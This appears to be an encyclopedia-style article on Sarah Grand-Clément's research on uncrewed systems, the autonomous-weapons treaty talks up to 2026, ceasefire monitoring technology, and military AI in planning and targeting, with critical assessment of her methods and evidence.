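# Sarah Grand-Clément on military AI, autonomy and international security governance

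## Background and research at RAND Europe, 2015 to 2021

Sarah Grand-Clément is a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, where she studies how new technology affects conventional arms and international security. UNIDIR's staff page *Sarah Grand-Clément* lists her under two programmes, Conventional Weapons (called Conventional Arms and Ammunition in another version of the page) and Security and Technology, and says she coordinates the institute's futures and foresight research. Her best-known work is a 2023 report on military uses of AI beyond weapons. She has also written introductory studies of uncrewed systems, meaning vehicles with no one on board and the equipment that controls them. She has a master's degree in Arab World Studies and was a senior analyst at RAND Europe before joining UNIDIR. UNIDIR confirms the RAND post but doesn't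 date it. A third-party career profile, The Org's *Sarah Grand-Clément*, dates her time at RAND Europe from August 2015 to April 2021 and her start at UNIDIR to May 2021. Her RAND publications from 2017 and 2018 are consistent with those dates. RAND prints her surname without the accent.

### UNIDIR and the Geneva debate on autonomous weapons

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN and, according to The Org, has operated since 1980. It is funded by voluntary contributions. Its staff do research and brief diplomats, but the institute cannot negotiate treaties or bind states, so its recommendations have no effect unless a government acts on them.

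Much of the diplomacy around Grand-Clément's subject takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its member states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a body of state representatives with a mandate to study one question. LAWS is the UN's name for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition. The difficulty is partly one of substance, because a wide definition could include the automatic guns that navies already use against incoming missiles, and a narrow one could exclude nearly everything that anyone plans to build. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text by objecting.

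Much of the argument there concerns meaningful human control, the idea that a person must keep real, informed influence over a decision, above all one to use force. It is hard to define what counts as "meaningful". An operator who has a few seconds to approve a target that software has picked, and cannot check why the software picked it, has formal control but very little influence. States disagree on whether a person must approve each attack or whether it is enough to set the type of target, the area and the duration beforehand.

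Confidence-building measures (CBMs) require less of governments. They are steps, such as sharing information or notifying others in advance, that aim to reduce mistrust and miscalculation. The classic example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states undertook to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The states did not give up any weapons. The announcements were meant to make neighbours less likely to mistake an exercise for the start of an invasion.

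UNIDIR's publications carry a notice that the views in them are the authors' and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN or the institute. A report that Grand-Clément signed alone is therefore evidence of her position but does not amount to UNIDIR policy. Readers cannot safely attribute an argument in a joint report to any one author unless the authors record who wrote which part. The same caution applies to her RAND years, since most of the studies described below have several authors.

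### Border security research for Frontex

RAND Europe is a not-for-profit policy research organisation with offices in Cambridge, Brussels and The Hague, and it does much of its work on commission. In December 2016 Frontex, the European Border and Coast Guard Agency, commissioned an 11-month study of how border security research gets from the laboratory into use. RAND completed the resulting report, *From Lab to Field* (Cox, Grand-Clement and colleagues, 2018), in December 2017, and Frontex published it the following February. Cox and Grand-Clement wrote the main report with Jacopo Bellasio and Giacomo Persi Paoli, who later became head of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme.

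Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, offered up to €73 million for border security projects in 2014–2015 and up to €55 million in 2016–2017, but some of the results were never put into practice.

To find out where projects got stuck, Cox and colleagues divided the process into eight steps: identifying a need, specifying and selecting a project, assembling money and people, doing the research, producing outputs, adoption by border guards, impact, and evaluation, which then exposes new needs and restarts the cycle. They warned that a new device is not yet a new capability, since equipment is only one of the eight components of a capability that NATO counts, along with others such as doctrine, training, personnel and facilities. Yet they placed building capabilities outside the scope of the study, a large omission from an inquiry into why technology does not reach the field.

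The evidence came from documents, interviews, surveys and workshops:

| Method | Size | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone interviews | 32 | 15 on the EU, 5 on the US, 5 on Canada, 4 on Australia, 2 on North Africa, 1 on Turkey |
| Survey of EU member states | 11 replies from 28 (39 per cent) | National contact points for Frontex |
| Survey of industry and academia | 5 replies from 52 (10 per cent) | Contacts of Frontex |
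| External workshop, Warsaw, 5 September 2017 | 30 experts | National border guard agencies, Frontex, other EU institutions |
| Internal workshops | 3 | Senior RAND Europe researchers |

The surveys were even weaker than these response rates suggest. Of the 11 national contact points that replied, three said they did no work related to border security research and one had no time to fill in the form. That left seven completed questionnaires from governments and five from everyone else.

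Cox and colleagues heard that the experts who judged research proposals did not always know enough about border guards' needs. Applicants to Horizon 2020 had to describe the impact they expected, yet the programme had no overarching system for assessing impact. If a research programme started long after an agency identified a need, that need could have changed or disappeared by the time there was a product. Some products cost more than border guards could afford or did not work with the older systems already in use. One interviewee attributed part of the problem to the guards being operational generalists who stay with the tools they know. National authorities also did not always hear what EU projects had found.

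The evidence on two of the obstacles, intellectual property and money, is mixed. Partners in an EU-funded project keep the rights to what they develop, which can stop border guards outside the project from taking it further. In the United States, according to the report, the federal government owns what its research programmes produce. Cox and colleagues could not tell from their interviews how far American border guards develop the research they are free to use, so the comparison does not establish that European ownership rules are to blame. An evaluation of Horizon 2020's predecessor had found too little funding for bringing results to market, but a Frontex representative told the team that member states reportedly used only half of what another EU source, the Internal Security Fund, made available to them. If so, a shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation.

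The report has three recommendations for Frontex, which the team broke down into nine interventions:

- Frontex should make information and contacts easier to find. It could keep a central repository of research results and funding opportunities, record the lessons of each project, and broker connections between researchers and border guards.
- It should tie projects to operational needs. Here the proposals include collecting national requirements in one place, arguing for research priorities within the EU institutions, using prizes and challenges alongside ordinary procurement, and setting up a horizon-scanning function that would issue a "key trends" document every quarter.
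- It should help border guards adopt what research produces, through mixed project teams, demonstrations, pilot programmes and easier access to funds for commercialisation.

Cox and colleagues wrote that their lists of good practices and challenges rested largely on interviewees' views, that low response rates made it hard to generalise, and that border guards and Frontex staff had dominated the Warsaw discussion. Frontex's involvement is another reason for caution. It paid for the study, recommended interviewees, sent out the industry survey, hosted the workshop and gave feedback as the work went on, and the study was about what Frontex itself should do next. The findings may still be right. On intellectual property, for example, a Frontex representative and three industry respondents made similar complaints from different positions. But the report is much better evidence that these obstacles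 exist than of how often each one stops a project. The evidence for the nine interventions is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples of organisations that already do something similar, without a comparison to show that they get more research into use as a result.

### Digital skills and the armed forces

Grand-Clément's earlier work on technology dealt with education rather than arms. On 6 and 7 March 2017 RAND Europe and the Corsham Institute, a British not-for-profit, brought together senior figures from universities, industry, government and charities at St George's House, Windsor Castle, to discuss how digital technology could help people acquire skills. *Education*, a short paper by Devaux, Belanger and colleagues, including Grand-Clément, gave the participants background for the discussion, and focus groups provided the views of pupils aged 10 to 18. Grand-Clement (2017), *Digital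 learning*, reports on the event. The participants distinguished technical skills such as programming from the wider ability to find information and judge its quality, and complained that employers often could not say what skills their staff already had. Grand-Clément was the report's sole author, but it records the participants' opinions, and she cautioned that not everyone present would necessarily have endorsed all of them.

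Her defence work at RAND Europe included *Understanding resilience as it affects the transition from the UK Armed Forces* (Cox, Grand-Clement and colleagues, 2018), a five-author study of people leaving the British armed forces. The Forces in Mind Trust, a charity, wanted to know whether resilience helps people returning to civilian life. RAND Europe had consulted experts for the Frontex study, but here it reviewed existing literature, centred on a systematic review of academic work. Supportive peers, satisfying employment and good mental health were found to help. The evidence on resilience itself was thin and mixed, as resilience seemed to support some transitions and hinder others. The team therefore looked at people in comparable situations, including former prisoners, the bereaved and young people leaving foster care, and found that resilience did play a part in how they coped. They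 recommended better data collection and new primary research, including studies that follow people over time. The result is modest, but other researchers can repeat a systematic review's search and check for omissions, which they cannot do with a workshop.

### What expert consultation and foresight can establish

A review of that kind is rarely possible for military AI, because armed forces keep much of their work secret, the systems change quickly, and the published record is patchy. Researchers in Grand-Clément's field mostly rely instead on interviews and workshops, as the Frontex study did, and on the foresight methods she now coordinates at UNIDIR.

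Interviews are good for learning how something works in practice. One procurement officer who explains why a device stayed in its box can establish that this kind of failure happens, and may describe a cause that no document mentions. Thirty such interviews still do not show how often it happens, because the interviewees are not a random sample but a mix of the researchers' contacts, people the client suggested and whoever agreed to talk. The Windsor participants spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting as long as they do not reveal who said it. Officials are franker under such terms, but readers cannot discount a remark for the speaker's interests. Among military interviewees, the people who know most may also be the least free to speak.

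Workshops also let participants argue and correct each other, and a researcher can see which disagreements remain after an afternoon's discussion. The outcome depends heavily on who is invited. If diplomats from twenty countries agree that a measure is sensible, it has some political prospects, but their agreement does not show whether it would prevent an accident.

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of important developments, especially in new technology. Cox and colleagues treated it as a way for an agency to spot threats and opportunities in time to prepare. It can help a ministry that is watching too few developments to find more, but it is poor at ranking them. Most early signs come to nothing, and a scan does not show what it has missed.

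Scenarios are meant to help planners examine their assumptions, but readers often mistake them for forecasts. *Alternative Futures Following a Great Power War* (Priebe, Frederick and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study in which Grand-Clément had no part, describes four invented near-term wars between great powers and how the strategic situation would change after each. Priebe and colleagues called these narratives plausible, which is a much weaker claim than calling them likely. Detail adds to the confusion because it makes a story more vivid, but each added detail also makes the story less probable, since more things have to come true together.

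In a serious game, people play roles under set rules to learn something. A group might act as two governments after an uncrewed aircraft crosses a border, with a facilitator feeding them incomplete reports. Games are good at exposing gaps in procedure, such as neither side having anyone to telephone. But the results depend on the designer's rules and are affected by the players' knowledge that no one will die. If the players avoid escalation in one session, that shows only how those players acted under those rules, and a different group might go to war.

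## Uncrewed systems and the autonomous weapons debate, from 2021

Much of Grand-Clément's early work at UNIDIR dealt with drones and their counterparts on land and at sea. In 2022 she and Theò Bajon published three primers for diplomats and other readers without technical training: *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, *Uncrewed Ground Systems* and *Uncrewed Maritime Systems*. In 2023 she was the sole author of *Uncrewed Aerial, Ground, and Maritime Systems*, which compares all three domains.

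### The primers and the compendium

The primers and the compendium draw on public sources and on interviews from October 2021 to February 2022 with experts from companies, universities, governments and international organisations. Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft funded the work. Grand-Clément and Bajon wrote for the states that belong to the Arms Trade Treaty, the expert group on LAWS, and the expert group on the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary system in which states report their transfers of major weapons.

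In the aerial primer, Grand-Clément and Bajon divide an uncrewed system into three parts. The vehicle structure comprises the frame, the power source and propulsion, the communications, and the electronics and sensors, including those used for navigation. The payload is whatever the vehicle carries but does not need in order to run, such as extra sensors, medical supplies or a missile. Weapons are therefore payload, and the same vehicle can carry a parcel on one flight and a bomb on another. The remote-control system consists of the operator and any wider crew, their interface, and the link to the vehicle.

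The three domains differ a good deal in maturity and in the risks that the primers and the compendium attach to them:

| Domain | Maturity and use at the time | Particular security concerns | Technical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial | Mature, in wide civilian and military use, open to many actors | Armed groups adapting commercial drones; little left to separate advanced civilian models from basic military ones | Endurance, payload capacity, propulsion |
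| Maritime | Limited military use, but growing | Hard to detect or identify; damage to undersea cables; smuggling and piracy; unclear law on military use in other states' economic zones | Real-time communication underwater, long-term power, reliable autonomy |
| Ground | Least developed, confined to particular places and tasks | Growing interest in armed vehicles that navigate by themselves; police use of robots that can apply force | Endurance; wheels do badly off-road, tracks use more power, and legs are slow and complex |

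Vehicles in all three domains can also spread to new users, and an adversary can jam or hack them. The evidence that they spread is decent. Grand-Clément and Bajon cite seven interviewees for the claim that low cost and ease of use have made drones available to many people, but five are anonymous, and readers cannot tell who employs those five.

They are more tentative about whether uncrewed systems make war more likely. They report others' claim that a government may use force more readily when it risks fewer of its own people. Uncrewed systems can also make escalation less likely. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

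The aerial primer comes closest to a policy recommendation when Grand-Clément and Bajon suggest that governments classify systems by what they can do, and give less weight to whether they were designed for military use. Civilian drones keep exceeding the technical thresholds in export controls, and inventors are building craft that both fly and swim, which fit poorly into arms control categories based on domain. The suggestion is sensible, but capability is harder for a customs officer to check than weight or wing type.

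The comparison's description of military use in the maritime domain as limited soon became outdated. The interviews ended the month Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in October 2022 Ukraine attacked Russian warships at Sevastopol with explosive uncrewed boats. The broader ranking has held up better, and Grand-Clément still singled out drones as the particular concern in *Armed and dangerous?*, her summary of three webinars held in 2024.

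### Steering a vessel and firing its weapon

The most useful passage in this work for the debate on autonomous weapons is the definition of "autonomy" in the maritime primer. Bajon and Grand-Clément use the word for a vehicle's ability to navigate and identify objects with the help of AI, and they exclude any automation or autonomy in the use of a lethal payload. The other texts define it in much the same way.

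An armed system can have a lot of autonomy in navigation and none in the use of its weapon, or the reverse. On an uncrewed patrol boat, software might plot the course, read the radar and cameras, and steer around a ferry, while the gun cannot fire until an operator watching the video ashore gives the order. A moored naval mine cannot go anywhere, but it explodes when a passing ship triggers its sensor, without anyone deciding at that moment whether it should.

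Diplomats who treat these as one quality will write rules that cover the wrong systems. A ban on "autonomous vessels" would cover the patrol boat, along with civilian survey craft and minesweepers, but would miss a pier-mounted gun that picks its own targets. The confusion can also help a government defend a doubtful weapon, because it could truthfully call a vehicle remotely piloted if a person steers it, even if software chooses what it shoots at. Bajon and Grand-Clément use the distinction only to define the primer's scope, and its value for drafting rules is an inference.

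The distinction is hardest to maintain for object identification, which they group with navigation. That makes sense for an unarmed boat, which has to tell a buoy from a swimmer. On an armed boat, the same software may also label a contact as hostile, and the operator may decide to fire largely because of that label. In an invented example, 1,000 boats pass and ten are hostile. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 boats. Roughly one in seven of the 59 or so flagged boats is hostile. An operator with time to look at each one can correct the errors, but one who approves every flag will mostly attack civilians, even though a person formally made each decision.

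To get from there to a weapon that fires by itself, the manufacturer only has to connect the label to the trigger, with a rule such as "fire on any hostile contact inside this area". The change requires no better navigation and no new sensor, and an inspector looking at the hull would probably see no difference.

Jamming also gives developers a reason to build vehicles that can navigate without a radio link, as Grand-Clément and Bajon note in their discussion of defences against drones. But a jammer that stops the operator from steering also stops the operator from approving a shot. The armed force must then either accept that the weapon cannot fire while the link is down or let software decide whether to fire. In the compendium, Grand-Clément also warns that an adversary could manipulate a vehicle's image recognition. This might cause an unarmed vehicle to collide with something, and it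 could lead an armed one to show the operator the wrong target. Her 2023 report on military AI examines how much control people keep over steps such as target recognition that come before the decision to fire.

### Positions on a treaty and the outcome in 2026

States in the CCW talks broadly accept that international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough. The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take precautions.

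Supporters of a treaty want it to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and restrict the others by type of target, area and duration. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in November 2026 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Deen (2026) reported in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for an instrument with "clear prohibitions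 and restrictions".

Their main argument is that existing law is based on the assumption that a person makes the judgement. It requires a commander to weigh civilian harm against military gain but has no rule on how much of the weighing the commander may leave to a machine. They also fear that the weapons will become too common to regulate.

The United States, Russia, India and Israel are among the main opponents of negotiations, according to Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group quoted in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Opponents of a treaty argue that indiscriminate attacks are already illegal whatever the weapon, and that governments can apply the law through their own weapons reviews, training and rules of engagement. They also argue that precise autonomous weapons might spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would hit. These are serious points,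 but they depend on national reviews that other states cannot inspect. Several of the opponents also have an interest in the outcome because they make the weapons.

Other proposals fall between these positions. In 2023 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed draft articles that listed prohibitions but derived them all from existing law. China proposed in 2022 to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict armies very little.

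The treaty's supporters win large majorities in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote and whose resolutions do not bind states. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) records that in November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The full Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026 a new resolution won 163 votes in the committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These totals exceed the 98 supporters of a binding instrument, which suggests that many governments will vote for more talks without committing themselves to a treaty.

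In early September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed on a text that an Agence France-Presse report carried by Geo News described as defining LAWS, though an expert group's text is not a legal definition.

The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces the drafting. A majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening the working draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning the text still called for states to negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia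 reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three they had been removed and states had agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold works for Lex International, which wanted a treaty, and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors. The news agencies confirm the result, though not every step that led to it. ABC News also reports the word "elaborate" and the 2028 date, and The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the weaker text to opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel. The expert group will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, but any one of the CCW's 128 parties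 can still block a binding result.

Some observers want to move the talks elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, and got strong treaties that the United States, Russia, China and India have not joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still pressure states outside it, but it would not bind the governments whose weapons cause most of the concern.

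Grand-Clément's contribution to the debate is technical. Her definition helps delegates specify which function a rule should cover. Supporters of a treaty can use it to draft a narrower prohibition, and opponents can use it to argue that much autonomy is harmless. The definition does not settle how much human control the law should require or whether new rules should be legally binding. The compendium mentions the LAWS expert group as an intended reader, but this does not show that delegates used it.

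In the compendium, Grand-Clément discusses the security risks without taking a side on a treaty, and she has made no known public statement for or against one.

### Technology for monitoring ceasefires

Grand-Clément also studied how drones and AI could help monitor ceasefires. Her sole-authored *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (2022) was the first joint report of UNIDIR's arms and technology programmes. Monitors normally observe a ceasefire in person, but this can be too dangerous, as it was in Syria in 2016. The parties can also obstruct monitors, as they did in Ukraine, where European monitors could not leave their patrol base.

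To learn what monitors would need to watch, she reviewed more than 60 ceasefire agreements from 2000 to 2021. She then matched 18 technologies to nine kinds of activity, drawing on published research, interviews and a workshop. Drones were among the most versatile, with at least some use for monitoring every activity except propaganda and hate speech. She treated AI as a tool for analysing data from many sources, and found that ceasefire missions had so far used technology mostly to collect data and seldom to analyse it. She advised combining several kinds of sensor, so that one makes up for another's weaknesses, and keeping people involved.

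She found technology less suited to verification than to monitoring. A drone can monitor a ceasefire line by filming a lorry that crosses it. Verification means investigating the incident and deciding whether it broke the agreement, which may depend on what the lorry carried, who sent it and what the parties meant by the relevant clause. The patrol boat's operator similarly has to decide what to do even when the label is accurate, but a ceasefire mission can usually take days to decide and can ask both sides.

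The report cites research finding that monitored ceasefires last longer, and an estimate that about 70 per cent have no monitoring arrangement. Grand-Clément does not claim that cheap sensors would make more ceasefires last, and the research does not establish this, because parties that accept monitors may already be more serious about stopping. She concludes that trust plays a very important part in whether the parties accept a technology, but her study does not cover the acceptability of such tools. Her report is therefore more useful to a mission choosing equipment than to a mediator who has to persuade two armies to accept it.

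## The 2023 report on military AI beyond weapons

After studying drones and ceasefires, Grand-Clément examined how armed forces might use AI before anyone fires a weapon in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (2023). She called selecting and engaging a target "downstream" tasks, and the planning, intelligence, supply and training that come first "upstream" tasks. She argued that diplomats who discuss military AI should discuss both.

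For a decade, until 2023, nearly all international discussion of AI and security was about autonomous weapons, according to Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

### Method and list of tasks

Grand-Clément began with existing literature and interviews. In the interviews, held in 2022, former soldiers, government representatives and technical specialists reviewed her list of tasks and the uses of AI. Nine named experts discussed those uses and their effects at a workshop in October 2022. She validated the results through more interviews in August and September 2023, three of them with named experts. She looked ahead to 2035, which she thought was near enough to forecast realistically and far enough away for slow military procurement to have made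 a difference.

She arrived at 18 upstream tasks:

| Functional area | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Command and control (8) | Analyse targets; choose weapons and how many to use; assess weapons' effects; estimate civilian harm and ways to reduce it; plan the mission; plan for contingencies; adapt manoeuvres during battle; assess the campaign's impact |
| Information management (7) | Clean and combine surveillance data; analyse that data; analyse friendly and enemy capabilities; analyse the environment; summarise the key points; pass information along the chain of command; keep information and communications secure |
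| Logistics (2) | Support deployment with equipment, transport and personnel; monitor the condition of people and equipment |
| Training (1) | Train personnel and run simulations |

The list of tasks is not based on any particular army's doctrine, and it leaves out payroll, personnel administration and emergency medical care. For each task, Grand-Clément described what AI could already do and what experts considered "fairly certain" or "likely" by 2035.

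To compare these capabilities, Grand-Clément assigned each one up to two of five categories adapted from a European Commission taxonomy. Reasoning means turning data into knowledge, and perception means mapping the surroundings through sensors. Communication covers written and spoken language, planning covers designing and carrying out strategies, and learning means improving from experience without explicit programming. In her example, software that analyses whether terrain is passable counts as both perception, because it has to detect obstacles, and reasoning, because it has to infer whether anyone can get through. One person assigned all the categories twice, compared the two rounds and adjusted them where necessary. Grand-Clément then calculated each category's share within each functional area and concluded that reasoning and learning would be the focus in the near future.

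The shares are only approximate. Coding everything twice catches slips, but it does not show whether a second person would have made the same choices. The shares also count entries on a list, so they would have been different if Grand-Clément had split one entry into two, even though the technology would be the same.

The group of experts was small and overlapped with her other sources. Two workshop participants, Andrew Lohn and Peter Svenmarck, had each co-written a study she used, and a third, Jason Lin, later reviewed the draft. Lohn also spoke at UNIDIR's launch on 16 October (UNIDIR 2023). Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it means the workshop was not an independent check on the literature. To her credit, Grand-Clément recorded several disagreements, for example over whether AI could already write automatic reports.

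### Estimating civilian harm

Estimating civilian harm, the fourth task on the list, is an example of an upstream task that can shape a decision to use force. According to Grand-Clément, AI in 2023 could identify basic "patterns of life", such as traffic trends, and predict how much damage a given weapon would do to a given target. She expected that by 2035 it would produce more detailed patterns, broken down by demographic group, and simulate the consequences of each choice of weapon.

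Suppose a planner wants to destroy an ammunition depot beside a market. The software estimates that 60 civilians are nearby at noon and two at three in the morning, so the commander weighs two expected deaths against the value of the depot and orders a strike at three. But displaced families have started sleeping in the market since the data was last updated. The commander made the decision personally and may have applied the law carefully, but relied on a wrong estimate. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes this problem as applying the law to a representation of the situation that the decision-maker cannot test.

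Better estimates could also save lives, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and therefore do not get them. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines US operations in Somalia, where American forces introduced software from Project Maven in December 2017. Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage and other intelligence. Shabibi found no evidence that the software had reduced civilian harm. Shabibi also reports that harm increased, but the timing alone does not show that the software was the cause.

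### Human judgement

The experts Grand-Clément consulted raised much the same worries about upstream tasks as others had raised about weapons. The first was opacity, because officers who cannot see why software rates a building as a headquarters will find it hard to contest the rating, and may end up distrusting the software or relying on it too much. Overreliance can begin before the system produces any output, if staff collect only the data it can use. It can also lead them to miss context, because a summary may leave out culture, emotion and unwritten social norms.

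Loss of skill was another concern. If software does most of the planning, fewer people will know how to plan when the electricity or computing power fails. Grand-Clément cites research on airline pilots whose manual flying worsened with automation. The comparison is reasonable, but the research is not evidence about military planners. She acknowledges that people's reactions to AI will vary with age, background and military culture.

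She then asks whether human control matters for tasks that armed forces call "low risk", and who decides which tasks qualify. Even summarising documents can be dangerous. If software condenses 40 reports and drops the one that says a barracks now houses families, the omission can do as much damage as a false target label. Grand-Clément offers no rule for sorting the tasks. One possibility is to sort them by how likely someone is to notice and correct an error before it hurts anyone. By that standard, summarising intelligence needs far more supervision than drawing up a staff rota, though both are upstream tasks.

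The experts also feared that AI would speed up operations until people could no longer keep up. Grand-Clément was sceptical, writing that people will still determine the tempo and can choose to control it unless armed forces remove them from the process entirely.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tests that argument. According to O'Connor, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence and speeds up targeting. That is about one target every minute and a half, but teams can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance, so we can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. According to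 investigative reporting cited by Human Rights Watch, Israeli officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a system called Lavender.

Grand-Clément is right that people chose this pace, but the commander who sets it is not the analyst who checks the targets, and the analyst usually cannot slow the campaign down. Her point is more useful as an argument about responsibility. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a method that leaves little time for checking cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse.

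One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor writes that media reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is too early to say how much AI contributed.

Her other counterpoint is that people also act on false information, and that nobody has settled what error rate to accept from a human or from a machine. Human and machine error rates differed widely in DASH 3, a US Air Force experiment in 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that human staff took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and only 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool took less than a minute and reached 97 per cent. If those figures held up in real operations, a rule that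 people must write every plan would make the plans worse. But "viable" here means that a plan could work militarily, so the figures don't measure civilian harm, and someone still has to find the 3 per cent of AI plans that fall short.

### The forecast and what has happened since

Grand-Clément expected gradual change, with no revolution in these tasks in the near term. Most of the capabilities she listed for 2035 were improvements on existing ones, mainly through more data and better reasoning. She cautioned, however, that the rapid advance of large language models might make capabilities related to generative AI, which produces text or images, mature sooner. The workshop had taken place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and in 2023 some of her experts thought that a few of the "near-future" capabilities already existed.

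The caveat was well judged, and the forecast was too slow. She listed planning across several domains, such as air, space and cyber, among the capabilities to expect by 2035. AI tools already produced such plans in DASH 3, two years after she published. According to Human Rights Watch, by 2026 US forces were reportedly using Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets in Iran and help select munitions. She was more accurate about the direction of change, since these systems largely do what she described, combining more data and proposing options from it.

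The Air Force results call for some caution because Henley works in public affairs for the unit's parent wing and the combat was simulated. An earlier round, DASH 2, had gone less well. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In DASH 3, the organisers did not fully integrate weather into the simulation and had people add its effects by hand, so the better score does not show that developers have solved that problem.

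Grand-Clément mapped what was technically feasible and deliberately left out adoption, warning that armed forces might never use some capabilities that worked. Adoption in the United States has been uneven. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. But he said that the department was not good at connecting its logistics and supply-chain data, and another official called secure computing power one of its biggest challenges.

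Both remarks support her warning that data and infrastructure could hold AI back. Myers (2026), in *The Army wants its units to use more data*, likewise reports that many US Army units are not built to use more data. Logistics has still made some progress. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technical specialists working alongside the staff of US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps during the Iran war. Such prototypes are still far from a system with 100,000 users.

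There is less evidence on how AI affects the outcome of wars. Grand-Clément wrote that its impact remained unknown. The next year, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) at her former employer reached a similar view in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, naming "deep uncertainty" as one of their most important findings. The Iran campaign has not resolved that uncertainty. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

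### Less visible uses and the boundary with weapons

Grand-Clément gives a political reason for bringing upstream tasks into multilateral talks. She suggests that decision-makers may find AI less controversial in these tasks because it is less visible, and that armed forces may therefore be more likely to adopt it. Uncertainty about who is using what could then create insecurity between states. She recommends that governments consider the whole range of tasks in their national policies as well as in international forums.

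A 2019 American raid in Syria supports the point about visibility. As special forces attacked the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends killed beside him were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Shabibi notes that Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Diplomats could not have discussed this use of AI in 2019 because they did not know about it.

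It is less clear that low visibility makes AI easier to adopt. People did object to Project Maven's role in targeting once they knew about it, and Google withdrew in 2018 after protests, but the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. Stanley described the department as "really good" at tactical uses and weak on logistics, whereas one would expect supply and maintenance to be well ahead of targeting if controversy were holding AI back. Military value seems to have mattered more than a lack of controversy, at least in the United States.

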